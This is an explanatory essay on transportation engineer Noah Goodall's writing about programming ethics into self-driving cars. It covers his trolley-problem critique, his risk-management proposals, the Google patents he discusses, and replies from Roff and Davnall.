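# Noah Goodall's writing for general readers on programming ethics into self-driving cars

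## Who Noah Goodall is and what he wrote for general readers

Noah Goodall is a transportation engineer in Virginia who writes about the ethics of self-driving cars, specifically how they distribute risk among their passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. Software does all the driving in these cars, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over. His main article for general readers appeared in 2016 in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineering society IEEE.

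Goodall works for the Virginia Transportation Research Council in Charlottesville, the research division of the state's Department of Transportation. His staff page, *Noah J. Goodall, Ph.D., P.E*, listed him as a senior research scientist in February 2026. He holds three degrees in civil engineering from the University of Virginia. His reports for the council cover topics such as the cost of freeway congestion, collision warnings for transit buses and electric pickup trucks, and none deals with ethics. His most cited paper in Exaly's citation index, *List of Publications by Year* (2024), is about traffic signals that use data from connected vehicles. A paper on the ethics of crashing is second, with four fewer citations.

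He came to that topic through a gap in the engineering research. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) reported that he knew of no published work on how a highly automated car should crash when it can no longer avoid crashing. The American laws he checked did not address the question either, and only required a human to be available to take the wheel. The question now falls to engineers because a car's software follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier, with time to think, whereas a human driver in trouble improvises.

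The Virginia Department of Transportation sponsored another of his papers from 2014, *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, which is about whether a car should sometimes accept a small risk to its own passengers to spare other road users an equal or larger one. In *Risk Management*, a talk at the University of Southampton, Goodall (2017) pointed out that the US road-safety agency had asked developers to consider ethics in its 2016 guidelines but dropped the request a year later. Any specific ethical standard would therefore have to come from industry.

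### The trolley problem and the press

By 2016, most readers who had heard anything about the ethics of self-driving cars had heard of the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whether one may cause one death to prevent several. The British philosopher Philippa Foot set out the first version in 1967. As retold in *Controllable Planning, Responsibility, and Information in Automatic Driving Technology* (2019), a runaway tram is heading for five people, and the driver can either do nothing or turn onto a side track, where one person will die instead. Judith Jarvis Thomson added a series of variants in 1976.

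Two versions of the trolley problem matter most for what followed. In the switch version, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. Both choices trade one life for five, but according to the Prindle Institute (2018), surveys find that a majority think it permissible to pull the lever and that fewer approve of the push. The puzzle for philosophers is why the trade would be wrong on the bridge if it is acceptable at the switch.

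(Goodall's own retelling is a loose one. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, gives the footbridge version and then contrasts it with sacrificing one person "by refusing to act". In the usual switch version the bystander does act.)

A few substitutions turn the puzzle into a story about cars, as Goodall explains in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, a research article he also published in 2016. The car replaces the trolley, its software replaces the bystander, and a road with a barrier along the edge replaces the track. Some versions put the passenger's life at stake. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* describes one devised by the philosopher Jason Millar. A child wanders into the road at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either kill the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

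Journalists began writing about the ethics of self-driving cars early. Google revealed its test fleet in October 2010, and in June 2012 The Economist asked whether a driverless car should swerve to avoid pedestrians if that meant hitting other vehicles or endangering its occupants (quoted in Love of All Wisdom, 2012). That November, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published "Moral Machines" on The New Yorker's website, the piece that later writers kept returning to. Marcus argued that machines would soon need some system of ethics, whether or not their makers wanted to supply one. Nicholas Carr took up the theme in "Moral code," on the blog Rough Type. He imagined a Google car crossing a bridge at 50 miles an hour when a scuffle on the walkway sends three schoolchildren into its path, and it must run them over or swerve off the bridge.

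Some examples from these years were less lurid. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an Atlantic article that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reposted under Bryant Walker Smith's name, opens with a small tree branch poking into the road. A human driver would drift over the center line and carry on, but a self-driving car that obeys the ban on crossing a double yellow line might stop suddenly, and the driver behind might hit it. Goodall also used this example, which he credits to the philosopher Patrick Lin.

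By 2015 the deadly version of the dilemma was a common headline. Techdirt's *Should Your Self-Driving Car Be Programmed To Kill You* (2015) put it in the title, and Fortune (2015) acknowledged that the cars would probably be safer than human drivers in most cases before turning to the exceptions. About three weeks after Goodall's Spectrum article appeared online, the journal Science published six online surveys on the same dilemma. Markoff (2016), in *Should your driverless car hit a pedestrian to save your life?*, reported the surveys' finding that people want to ride in a car that puts its passengers first.

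Goodall was no outsider to this tradition. The central example in the first of his two 2014 papers is Marcus's bridge, slightly altered.

### The two papers of 2014

The longer of the two, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, appeared in Transportation Research Record, a journal for transport researchers. In it Goodall defends three claims, the first being that self-driving cars will crash. He writes that a car would need to drive 725,000 miles without a crash or human help before anyone could say with 99 percent confidence that it crashes less often than a human driver. For fatal crashes, the figure was 300 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 435,000 miles at the time, under close supervision.

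Even a perfect self-driving car could not avoid every crash. If it is waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side and a distracted truck driver approaches from behind, perfect sensors and instant reactions will not get it out. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, a position from which every possible path ends in a collision. On a road with pedestrians, deer and human drivers, no software can guarantee that a car will stay out of one. The car also cannot rely on handing control to a person. Highway designers allow a driver 7 to 14 seconds to take in an unusual situation at 100 kilometers an hour, and a crash may come with far less warning.

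The second claim is that some of the decisions before a crash are moral ones. In Goodall's version of the bridge case, an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for it alone. It can hit the bus head-on, for a moderate crash that involves both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past. If the bus happens to correct its course, nobody is hurt, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely, and otherwise the crash is severe for both. To choose, the software needs some way to score each path, and Goodall offers what he calls a primitive one:

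$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X stands for the possible outcomes of one path, s(x) for the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) for the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path. The sum is the path's expected harm. In his later writing, Goodall defines risk the same way, as the size of a possible harm multiplied by its likelihood. He thinks estimating the probabilities is the main technical difficulty, and that assigning the severities is the main moral one because someone has to rate death, injury and vehicle damage on a single scale.

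His third claim is that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software. He argues that fixed rules fail because computers follow them literally. A car under Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human, might not brake hard because braking causes whiplash. Minimizing total harm is easy to compute but gives results that many people would find repugnant. If a car programmed this way had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet. Goodall cites crash data showing that a woman is 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age in the same collision, and that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could recognize faces and was programmed only to minimize deaths would have to take these differences into account.

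The last approach is machine learning, in which the software learns ethics from examples. Goodall worries that it may learn what drivers do instead of what they think is right. A frightened driver, for example, might push a neighboring car into oncoming traffic. He also worries that a neural network cannot explain its decisions in a form that people can follow. A manufacturer could hide a preference for its own customers in the network, and nobody would find out until years of crash statistics revealed it.

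Goodall proposes three phases because no single method will do. In the first, which he thought feasible with 2014 technology, developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists agree on a public set of rules to limit overall damage. Injury is preferable to death, property damage to injury, and vulnerable road users get protection first. If the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car brakes and takes evasive action. The second phase adds a neural network. People score possible responses to real and simulated crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of an emergency, and the network learns from their scores. The first-phase rules still apply as limits on the network. In the third phase, software translates the network's reasoning into ordinary language so that investigators can understand and correct its decisions after a crash.

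Goodall did not build or test any of this, and the first phase is in tension with his earlier arguments. He argues that people cannot state their morals as rules and that minimizing damage treats some people unfairly, but then asks a committee to write rules that minimize damage. He tries to resolve this by keeping to principles that nearly everyone accepts. That seems fine for preferring injury to death, but less so for putting vulnerable road users first. Two years later, in Spectrum, he argued against an absolute version of that rule.

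"Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles" (Goodall, 2014), a companion book chapter, answers nine objections to doing this research at all. Three of those objections reappear in his writing for general readers.

One objection is that crashes which pose a real moral dilemma are too rare to bother with. Goodall replies that ethical questions arise wherever there is risk, and that all driving involves risk. He quotes a New Yorker profile of Google's engineers, who were already asking what the car should do about a cat, a deer or a child in the road. He adds that the trolley problem is in one respect simpler than ordinary driving, because it offers a single choice with known results. His reply shifts the subject from crashes to risk, without showing that the dramatic dilemmas are common. Most of his later work follows from that shift.

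Another objection is that the car only needs to obey the law. Goodall answers with the example of the tree branch, which a law-abiding car would wait behind until somebody cleared the road. Legislators could write an exception, but they would then have to define words like "obstruction" and "safe" for a machine that can never identify objects with complete certainty. He concedes that enough such laws, written in terms a computer could apply, would solve the problem, though existing law fell far short of that.

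The remaining argument is that the car should simply minimize damage. Goodall answers that this ignores individual rights. A car choosing between two vehicles to hit would aim for the one with the better safety rating, which would penalize the people who had paid for safety.

In the chapter, Goodall answers what he called perhaps the strongest objection, that anything that delays self-driving cars leads to deaths the cars would have prevented. He replies that the safety gains were still speculative, that cyclist deaths could rise even if total deaths fell, and that the public would have to trust the cars before accepting them. The objection does not reappear in Spectrum.

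### The pieces and their readers

In 2016, Goodall began presenting these arguments to general readers. The last piece in the series, *More Than Trolleys* (Goodall, 2019), describes four situations from routine driving that call for some ethical judgment.

| Date | Piece | Where | Main readers | Citations on Exaly, February 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 May 2016 (June issue) | *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* | IEEE Spectrum | The public and engineers | 100 |
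| 2017 | *From Trolleys to Risk* | American Journal of Public Health, 1 page | Public-health professionals | 17 |
| 18 December 2017 | *Risk Management* | Artificial Ethics Symposium, University of Southampton | Academics, including ethicists | none listed |
| 2018 | *How to Think About Driverless Vehicles* | American Journal of Public Health, 2 pages | Public-health professionals | 2 |
| 1 June 2019 | *More Than Trolleys* | Transfers, a journal of mobility studies, 14 pages | Mobility scholars, developers and regulators | 15 |

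Only the Spectrum article is really for the public. The others are written for professionals, most of them outside engineering, who have some work-related interest in the argument but need no mathematics to follow it. The 2016 article on trolley problems and risk management belongs with the research papers.

Evidence of how widely the Spectrum article circulated is patchy. A Georgia Tech course kept a copy in its folder of materials for spring 2022, which shows little more than use in one classroom. Reporters did come to treat Goodall as a source. Ethics Alarms (2017), a blog, reproduced part of a Business Insider piece that quoted him and the philosopher Ryan Jenkins on how careful a car must be around people near the road. However, Business Insider could just as easily have found him through his research papers.

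The article has 100 citations, close to the *Machine Ethics* chapter's 110 and well below the Transportation Research Record paper's 199. Rankless' *Noah J. Goodall*, a 2026 profile built on a different database, lists about 1,500 citations across all his work but gives no separate count for the Spectrum article. Citation counts don't show whether a scholar adopted Goodall's argument, rejected it, or cited it only to support the remark that self-driving cars raise ethical questions.

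## The argument of the 2016 IEEE Spectrum article

The Spectrum article opens with an imagined crash in 2034. One night a drunk man trips on the sidewalk and falls into the path of a self-driving car, which hits and kills him. The car had no time to brake, but it could have swerved across the double yellow line and hit an empty self-driving car in the next lane. The man's family sues the manufacturer. The car's sensor data confirm that the swerve was possible, and the family's lawyer asks the lead software designer why the car didn't make it.

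If a human had been driving, there would have been no case. The reasonable-person standard, the usual test for negligence, compares a driver's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person, who could not have swerved in time. In Goodall's story, that standard disappeared in the 2020s, after self-driving cars had cut crash rates by 90 percent. The courts of 2034 ask instead what a "reasonable robot" would have done.

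Whether real courts will ever apply such a test is disputed, but the argument requires only that somebody will be able to ask why the car did what it did. Goodall writes that no court asks this of a human driver, who panicked and acted on instinct. A self-driving car can record what it sensed, which alternatives it considered and how it chose among them. By 2016, California required companies testing these cars to hand over the sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision.

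The 2034 crash is a morally easy case because the only reason not to swerve was a traffic law. Goodall mentions no passengers in the car that hits the man, so swerving would have saved his life and damaged only some sheet metal.

### Why obeying the law is not enough

A developer's obvious defense is that the car followed the law and otherwise minimized damage. Goodall sees the appeal of this defense, which takes little effort and leaves lawmakers to define ethical behavior. But he objects, as in his 2014 chapter, that the law covers too little. In most states it relies on the driver's common sense and includes very little about the moments before a crash. A car that followed the letter of the law would run the man over rather than cross the line.

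An exception in the Code of Virginia (*Special regulations applicable on highways laned for traffic; penalty*) lets a driver cross a double yellow line to turn left, or to pass a pedestrian or a human-powered device such as a bicycle, "provided such movement can be made safely". Goodall takes this to mean that crossing is legal as long as the car doesn't crash. If so, the exception would not have covered the car in his story, which could save the man only by crashing into something else. It also doesn't cover passing a plastic bag or the tree branch from his earlier example.

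The word "safely" also leaves the hardest decision to developers. A self-driving car is rarely certain that a lane is clear. It estimates the probability, say 98 or 99.99 percent, and developers must decide in advance how high that probability has to be before the car may cross. They must also decide whether to accept a lower probability when the car is avoiding a fallen pedestrian than when it is avoiding a plastic bag.

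Then there are laws that most people think a driver should sometimes break. Google had acknowledged that its cars could exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic when driving slower would be dangerous. Goodall also cites Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton of Stanford, who argued against programming laws as hard constraints because drivers seem to treat most of them as costs, to be weighed against the time they save. His example is a car that follows a cyclist for miles because it refuses to edge over the line. (In Virginia, at least, the exception takes care of the cyclist.)

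### The two Google patents

A self-driving car that obeys every law still has to choose how to distribute risk. Most lanes are nearly twice as wide as a typical vehicle, and the law mostly doesn't specify where in the lane to drive. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014), a Google patent, describes software that makes this choice. The car identifies the objects around it, predicts when it will be alongside each one, and calculates how much room to leave. If it can't leave enough room for all of them, it gives some priority over others. With a truck on one side and a small car on the other, it moves off-center, toward the small car.

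Goodall grants that this seems sensible and that most drivers probably do it. But he argues that although the maneuver lowers the total risk, it unfairly shifts more of that risk onto the people in the small car simply because their car is small.

The patent only partly supports Goodall's account. He presents the maneuver as a way for the car to optimize its own safety, but Dolgov and Urmson also have the car give extra room to motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians because a collision with them would have more severe consequences. The car can even be forbidden from ever reducing its set distance from a pedestrian, while it may move closer to a guard rail or a small car. They have the car avoid trucks because trucks tend to wobble, which makes a collision more likely. But they don't consider the fragility of the people in the small car as they do that of cyclists, so Goodall's question about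 fairness still applies.

He adds that one driver's habit wouldn't matter much, but the same habit in every self-driving car could have substantial consequences. As an invented example, suppose that moving over adds one chance in 100 million of a collision each time a car passes a small one. A driver who passes 10,000 small cars a year would cause one extra crash every 10,000 years. Ten million cars with the same software would cause 1,000 extra crashes a year, all involving small cars. Ten million human drivers with the same habit would cause just as many, and Goodall thinks most drivers have it. But a company chooses the habit for its whole fleet at once and could have chosen another.

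Car makers shifted risk between people long before they wrote driving software. Stanford CIS (2012), a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, gave the example of antilock brakes. Without electronic stability control, these brakes lower the risk of a fatal collision for people outside the car but may raise it for those inside.

Goodall's other patent is closer to the arithmetic he has in mind. Google obtained it on the same day in July 2014 as Dolgov and Urmson's. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, imagined a car that has stopped behind a large truck and can't see the traffic light properly. It could move into the left lane for a better view, but the move carries risks of its own. The software adds up magnitude times probability for every bad event, much as Goodall's 2014 formula does:

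| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
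| **Total** | | | **8** |

The benefit of changing lanes is a better view of the traffic light. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points. The car has a 60 percent chance of reading it correctly from its current lane and a 90 percent chance from the left lane, so the move gains 30 points. Subtracting the risk cost of 8 leaves 22, which is above the patent's example threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car plans to turn right at the light, moving left also interferes with the turn, which adds a penalty of 50. The risk cost rises to 58, which exceeds the 30-point gain, and the car stays in its lane.

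Teller and Lombrozo offered these figures only as illustrations, and a patent doesn't prove that any car drove this way. Waymo, which took over Google's project, obtained another patent under the same title (Teller and Lombrozo 2022). But even made-up magnitudes imply how bad one outcome is relative to another. If a spoiled right turn counts for 50 and hitting a pedestrian for 100,000, then 2,000 spoiled turns are as bad as hitting one pedestrian. Anyone who fills in such a table makes this kind of moral judgment, whether or not they notice. The total also leaves out who bears each risk, which was Goodall's complaint about the lane patent.

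### Putting a price on the swerve

Goodall puts deaths and dented bumpers on the same scale by using the value of a statistical life, the amount judged worth spending to prevent one expected death across a population. For example, a safety measure that gives each of 100 people a 1 percent chance of being saved prevents one expected death. Goodall uses the US Department of Transportation's figure of $9.1 million.

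That figure comes from *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013), which averaged nine studies of the extra pay workers demand for riskier jobs. Trottenberg and Rivkin stressed that the figure puts a price on reductions in risk, not on life itself. If someone would pay $1,000 to lower their annual risk of death by one in 10,000, their value of a statistical life is $10 million.

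Goodall doesn't run the numbers for the double yellow line, but his figures make it easy to do. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that if the other lane isn't clear, the car will have a head-on crash that costs $9.1 million. If the car is confident to degree *c* that the lane is clear, then

$$\text{expected cost of crossing} = (1 - c) \times \$9.1\text{ million}$$

Suppose also that hitting the fallen pedestrian carries a 50 percent chance of death, for an expected cost of $4.55 million, and that hitting a plastic bag costs $100.

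| Obstacle | Expected cost of hitting it | Confidence that the lane is clear | Expected cost of crossing | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallen pedestrian | $4,550,000 | 98% | $182,000 | Cross |
| Plastic bag | $100 | 99.99% | $910 | Stay in lane |

The break-even point is 50 percent confidence for the pedestrian and about 99.999 percent for the bag. The car should therefore cross for the pedestrian at 98 percent confidence but not for the bag, even at 99.99 percent. Goodall asks whether the threshold should vary with the obstacle, and on these figures it should.

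The low threshold for the pedestrian is a reason to doubt the sum, though. At 51 percent confidence, the car would still cross the line, with a 49 percent chance of a head-on crash with people driving properly in their own lane. The sum counts their lives and the pedestrian's equally and does not account for the car bringing the danger to them.

The example also uses the $9.1 million figure outside its intended range. Trottenberg and Rivkin meant it for small risks, such as a one-in-10,000 annual chance of dying in a car crash, and warned that a constant value isn't appropriate for substantially larger ones. The example's 50 percent chance of death is 5,000 times larger. A designer could reply that engineers set the threshold long before anyone falls into the road, when each person's chance of falling is tiny.

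The two answers don't depend much on the exact dollar value placed on a life. That value cancels out of the pedestrian comparison because it appears on both sides. For the bag, any value above $1 million gives the same result, and the current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million.

### What the sums get wrong

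Goodall first objects that nobody knows the probabilities these calculations require. A typical American driver crashes once every 160,000 miles, or about every 12 years. Even with data from large fleets, it will take a long time to record enough crashes to estimate the odds for each of the many situations a car can get into. Yet an error of less than a hundredth of a percentage point can reverse the car's decision. In the plastic bag example, if the car's confidence were 99.999 percent instead of 99.99 percent, the expected cost of crossing would fall from $910 to $91 and the car should cross.

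The magnitudes are a harder problem. Goodall notes that the department also prices lost time, at $26.44 an hour for personal travel. Its prices for a life and an hour of travel imply that about 344,000 hours of delay, spread over any number of travelers, are as bad as a death. He thinks a tally of lost lives and wasted hours leaves out much of what matters morally when we expose people to risk, and he gives two examples.

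One example involves motorcyclists. In 2014 Goodall had used helmets to ask which of two riders a car should hit, but this example doesn't require a crash. A car that valued every life equally would give more room to a rider without a helmet, who is less likely to survive a collision, and less to a rider with one. Goodall calls this unfair. The helmeted rider put up with a helmet to be safer, and the car would give part of that benefit to someone else, even if the extra room only evened out the two riders' chances of being killed.

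In his other example, software uses past legal settlements to decide how much room a car should leave pedestrians in each district. Where injured pedestrians had settled for less, the estimated cost of a collision would be lower, so the car would pass closer. If they had settled for less because they lived in low-income neighborhoods, the software would expose poor people to more danger, although its programmers had meant no harm.

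The two examples call for opposite remedies. Trottenberg and Rivkin had already avoided the settlement problem in the department's own analyses by requiring one national value for preventing a death, regardless of age or income. A car maker could adopt the same rule, but treating lives equally is what puts the helmeted rider at a disadvantage. To protect that rider, the software would have to consider how people behave, and someone would have to decide which behavior counts.

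### Is the problem solvable?

After these objections, Goodall briefly uses trolley cases to stress-test simple rules. He then calls the ethics of self-driving cars "a solvable problem", citing as evidence other fields that have handled comparable risks and benefits. Doctors allocate donated organs partly by quality-adjusted life years, which weight years of life by health, and the military draft has exempted people in useful professions, such as farmers and teachers.

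Organ allocation supports Goodall's argument up to a point. According to *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, no single ethical principle for allocating scarce medical resources is widely accepted, and most systems combine several. Hospitals still transplant organs, so car makers might also be able to settle on workable rules without first resolving the disagreements in moral philosophy.

His description of the metrics is imprecise, however. *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* lists quality-adjusted life years among the aims of kidney allocation in the United States, Britain and Australia. But the American system in force when Goodall wrote was still based mainly on a waiting list, and its main innovation was to match kidneys to patients by expected survival.

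The kidney allocation policy also took a long time to agree on. Work began in 2003, according to the *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) from OPTN, the American organ-sharing network. Over nine years it involved hundreds of people, including patients and donors' families, as well as public forums and more than 50 simulations. The committee considered ranking patients by how many years of life they stood to gain from a particular kidney, but dropped the idea after complaints that it was too complex. It then dropped a plan to match donors and recipients by age because people might see it as age discrimination. The modest rule that remained gives the best 20 percent of kidneys first to the 20 percent of patients with the longest expected survival.

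UNOS (2013), the organization that administers the network, estimated that the modest rule would gain 8,380 life years, compared with 25,794 for the full ranking. By compromising, the committee gave up about two-thirds of the possible benefit for a system that people could follow and accept. According to *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*, the new system began in 2014, after more than a decade of discussion.

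The result did not stay settled either. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 127 articles on American organ allocation and found that the scores for different organs rest on inconsistent ethical standards. The kidney score rated organs from Black donors as riskier, with no identified physiological cause. The liver score, in use since 2002, disadvantaged women because it relied partly on a blood measure that tends to be lower in people with less muscle. It was not corrected until 2023. Like the measure in Goodall's low-income example, the liver score looked neutral but penalized a group. The kidney rules were open for public comment again in early 2025, with OPTN's *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025).

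The military draft is a weaker analogy. An official deciding whether to exempt a farmer has time to check the claim, and the farmer can argue the case. Draft exemptions also rank people by their usefulness to society, and a car that swerved to spare a teacher on that basis would alarm most of the people Goodall hopes to reassure.

Goodall concedes that self-driving cars face a greater challenge because they must decide quickly, with incomplete information, in situations their programmers often didn't foresee. Speed may be the lesser difficulty, since a committee could spend nine years on rules for cars too, and only applying them has to be fast. The more important difference is that organ allocation has a public body that holds hearings, publishes its rules and corrects them, whereas Goodall later expected ethical standards for cars to come from industry. The analogies show that a society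 can manage such decisions if it builds an institution to make and revise them, but not that a manufacturer can do so alone.

### A "thoughtful and defensible" answer

Goodall ends with a standard for developers. He thinks the public expects a rational justification that takes the ethics into account, not superhuman wisdom from a car, though he cites no evidence for this. A solution need not be perfect, he writes, "but it should be thoughtful and defensible." Earlier in the article, he predicts that regulators and litigators will be able to hold the cars to superhuman safety standards. That prediction is compatible with his closing claim about the public if he means that people will demand better driving than a human's but not better moral judgment.

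Because the standard applies to the reasons behind a decision, the article returns to the designer in the 2034 lawsuit. "The law forbids crossing the line" would be a true but poor answer, because it doesn't explain why the line mattered more than the man. A better answer would give the confidence threshold for crossing and explain how the company chose it and how the software weighed an empty car against a person. The family might still think the threshold was wrong, but they would have something specific to dispute.

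Goodall's standard makes it easier to reject a careless policy than to choose between careful ones. One manufacturer might give an unhelmeted motorcyclist extra room because that rider is more vulnerable. Another might treat all motorcyclists alike to avoid penalizing those who wear helmets. Both could defend their policies with reasons Goodall takes seriously.

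## Do trolley problems help or mislead?

Goodall never dismissed trolley problems, but he came to rely on them less. In Spectrum he uses them to test simple rules. He uses a tunnel case and an oncoming bus to show that a rule that sounds right, such as protecting vulnerable road users whatever the consequences, can require something few people would accept. Later in 2016 he warned that although these cases had made the ethics of self-driving cars famous, they could also damage the subject.

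### Goodall's move from trolleys to risk

Goodall gives this warning in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, which appeared that November, but he still sees two uses for trolley problems. Philosophers can change one detail, keep the death toll the same, and see whether people's intuitions change. If someone objects to pushing a man off a bridge but accepts pulling a switch that drops him through a trapdoor, physical contact may be what matters. Engineers can use trolley problems as hard cases for checking a proposed strategy, as Goodall did with the helmeted motorcyclist.

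Goodall worries about the publicity the trolley problem gets. Reporters like it because it is familiar and stark, but it is also easy to attack. It allows only two options, fixes their outcomes in advance, assumes the car knows everything around it, and describes a situation that rarely happens. If the public thinks it is the only ethical problem these cars raise, a critic who discredits it can dismiss the whole field. Goodall offers little evidence that critics do this, citing only one TechCrunch article.

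Goodall largely accepts that the trolley problem is artificial. In the tunnel, a real car could swerve as far as possible without hitting the wall, in case the child moves. It would also have to act on uncertain readings, which trolley problems leave out. In one of his examples, the car estimates a 90 percent chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk, a 70 percent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 percent chance that its blind spot is clear. If the 70 percent assumes that she is there, there is a 63 percent chance that she will be in the road and a 2 percent chance that there is a vehicle beside the car.

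Goodall argues that ethical decisions in driving are not rare, even though most drivers will never be in a fatal crash. A driver who takes a small risk to avoid a jaywalker, for example, endangers herself for a stranger to whom she owes no legal duty. She may do this by instinct, but someone has to specify what a self-driving car should do.

Goodall proposes risk management instead, partly because it always produces a recommended action and because investigators could trace the car's calculations after a crash and adjust them. He contrasts it with a strict ranking proposed by Gerdes and Thornton, in which a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might speed up for a 1 percent chance of missing another vehicle, when it could have braked and had a minor collision.

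Goodall also adds to his earlier criticisms of risk management. He notes that most people don't use the value of a statistical life when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners, and suggests that the value should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. That would partly fix the double-yellow-line calculation, which used an ordinary value for a 50 percent chance of death. He also borrows questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that can't be answered by multiplying magnitudes by probabilities, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, know about it and had any say in it.

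### Ethics in routine driving

In his Southampton talk a year later, Goodall defended trolley problems mainly as a survey tool. If a survey question leaves any ambiguity, he said, people invent ways to avoid the crash. He also passed on industry complaints that the examples were outlandish, such as whether the car should hit a criminal or a nun, and a little disrespectful to developers. Companies would rather work on the mistakes that lead to crashes.

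He then turned to driving in which nobody is about to crash, such as how closely a car follows the one ahead. Driving courses usually recommend a gap of two to four seconds, while Audi's adaptive cruise control offered gaps from 1 to 3.6 seconds. The gap a car needs depends largely on how its designers interpret the legal duty to be able to stop within the distance it can see. In a study Goodall cited, a car programmed to assume the vehicle ahead would stop needed a gap of only 0.29 to 0.88 seconds, and a freeway lane could carry 4,108 vehicles an hour. Without that assumption, the gap was 2.21 to 2.63 seconds and the lane carried 1,367. This one design choice therefore triples the lane's capacity but adds some risk, which the people in the car ahead share.

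Braking was another example. Google's cars were in 12 crashes in the 19 months before February 2016, and in 7 of them another vehicle hit the car from behind. Goodall suggested that this rate might be normal for suburban streets, that other drivers might be staring at the sensors, or that the cars might not slow down as people expect. He asked whether a self-driving car should brake with more regard for the vehicle behind, even though a driver who follows too closely is to blame for the danger.

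A car might also pull forward or swerve to escape a rear-end collision. Goodall works through such a case in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*. A distracted driver approaches a stopped self-driving car at 30 miles an hour. The self-driving car can move into the next lane, but a pedestrian is on the crosswalk ahead, and the driver needs 40 feet to stop even after noticing. If the self-driving car stays, it absorbs the impact and its passenger probably gets whiplash. A car that minimized total harm would stay even if the impact left its passenger quadriplegic, which Goodall thinks most people would find unacceptable.

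This is very nearly a trolley problem. It has two options, with a passenger's safety set against a pedestrian's life, and the answer depends on whether moving out of the way counts as harming someone or only as failing to protect them. Goodall's examples from ordinary traffic add probabilities but still raise the old puzzles. In his 2019 article, he describes the wider class of cases as situations where safety, mobility and legality conflict.

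### How the car decides

In *The folly of trolleys*, a Brookings Institution paper, Roff (2018) goes further than Goodall and treats the trolley problem as a red herring. Roff does not cite Goodall and was responding to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who had defended such cases as a way to prompt intuitions.

Roff's complaint is that a trolley problem misdescribes the machine. A bystander at a switch makes one choice with known results. A self-driving car makes a long sequence of choices from incomplete data, and each choice affects the next. Roff expects the cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting under uncertainty. The car never knows the true state of the road. It holds a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it as new sensor readings arrive. A policy π selects an action for each belief. In the usual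 notation, the value of a policy that starts from belief *b*₀ is

$$V^{\pi}(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\;\middle|\; b_0, \pi\right]$$

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest expected total. Roff's everyday example is a tired writer with a paper to finish. A nap is rewarding at once, but coffee followed by an early night gives more sleep overall.

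On this account, designers would have to train the car on hundreds or thousands of trolley problems and specify the right response, which the mathematics cannot supply, rather than simply insert an answer. Roff thinks the moral decisions that deserve attention are in the reward function, where engineers decide how much of one objective to give up for another, and in the cars' wider effects on cities. For instance, self-driving delivery cars might serve affluent neighborhoods and leave out districts that already lack grocery stores.

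Goodall would agree with most of this. But if people must specify the right response before training begins, they need some way to work it out, and comparing simplified cases is one way. Roff replies that philosophers have never agreed about the trolley problem. That is a good reason not to train a car on their verdicts, but a weaker reason to stop comparing cases. People also disagree about how much room a car should give a cyclist, and someone has to put a figure for that in the reward function too.

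### Why not just brake?

Engineers often answer trolley questions by saying that the car should brake. Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, gives a proper argument for that answer in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). Davnall responds to other writers on crash dilemmas and does not cite Goodall.

The argument starts from tires. Braking and turning both draw on the same limited grip between tire and road. Engineers usually write the limit as

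$$a_{\text{brake}}^2 + a_{\text{turn}}^2 \le (\mu g)^2$$

where the two accelerations are those of braking and turning, μ measures the grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A car that spends 60 percent of its grip on turning has 80 percent left for braking, so it loses speed more slowly. If it exceeds the limit it skids, and a skidding car may spin and hit something side-on. Davnall cites figures for a change of speed of 30 miles an hour, at which a driver's risk of death is 3 percent in a frontal impact and 25 percent when something strikes the side of the car.

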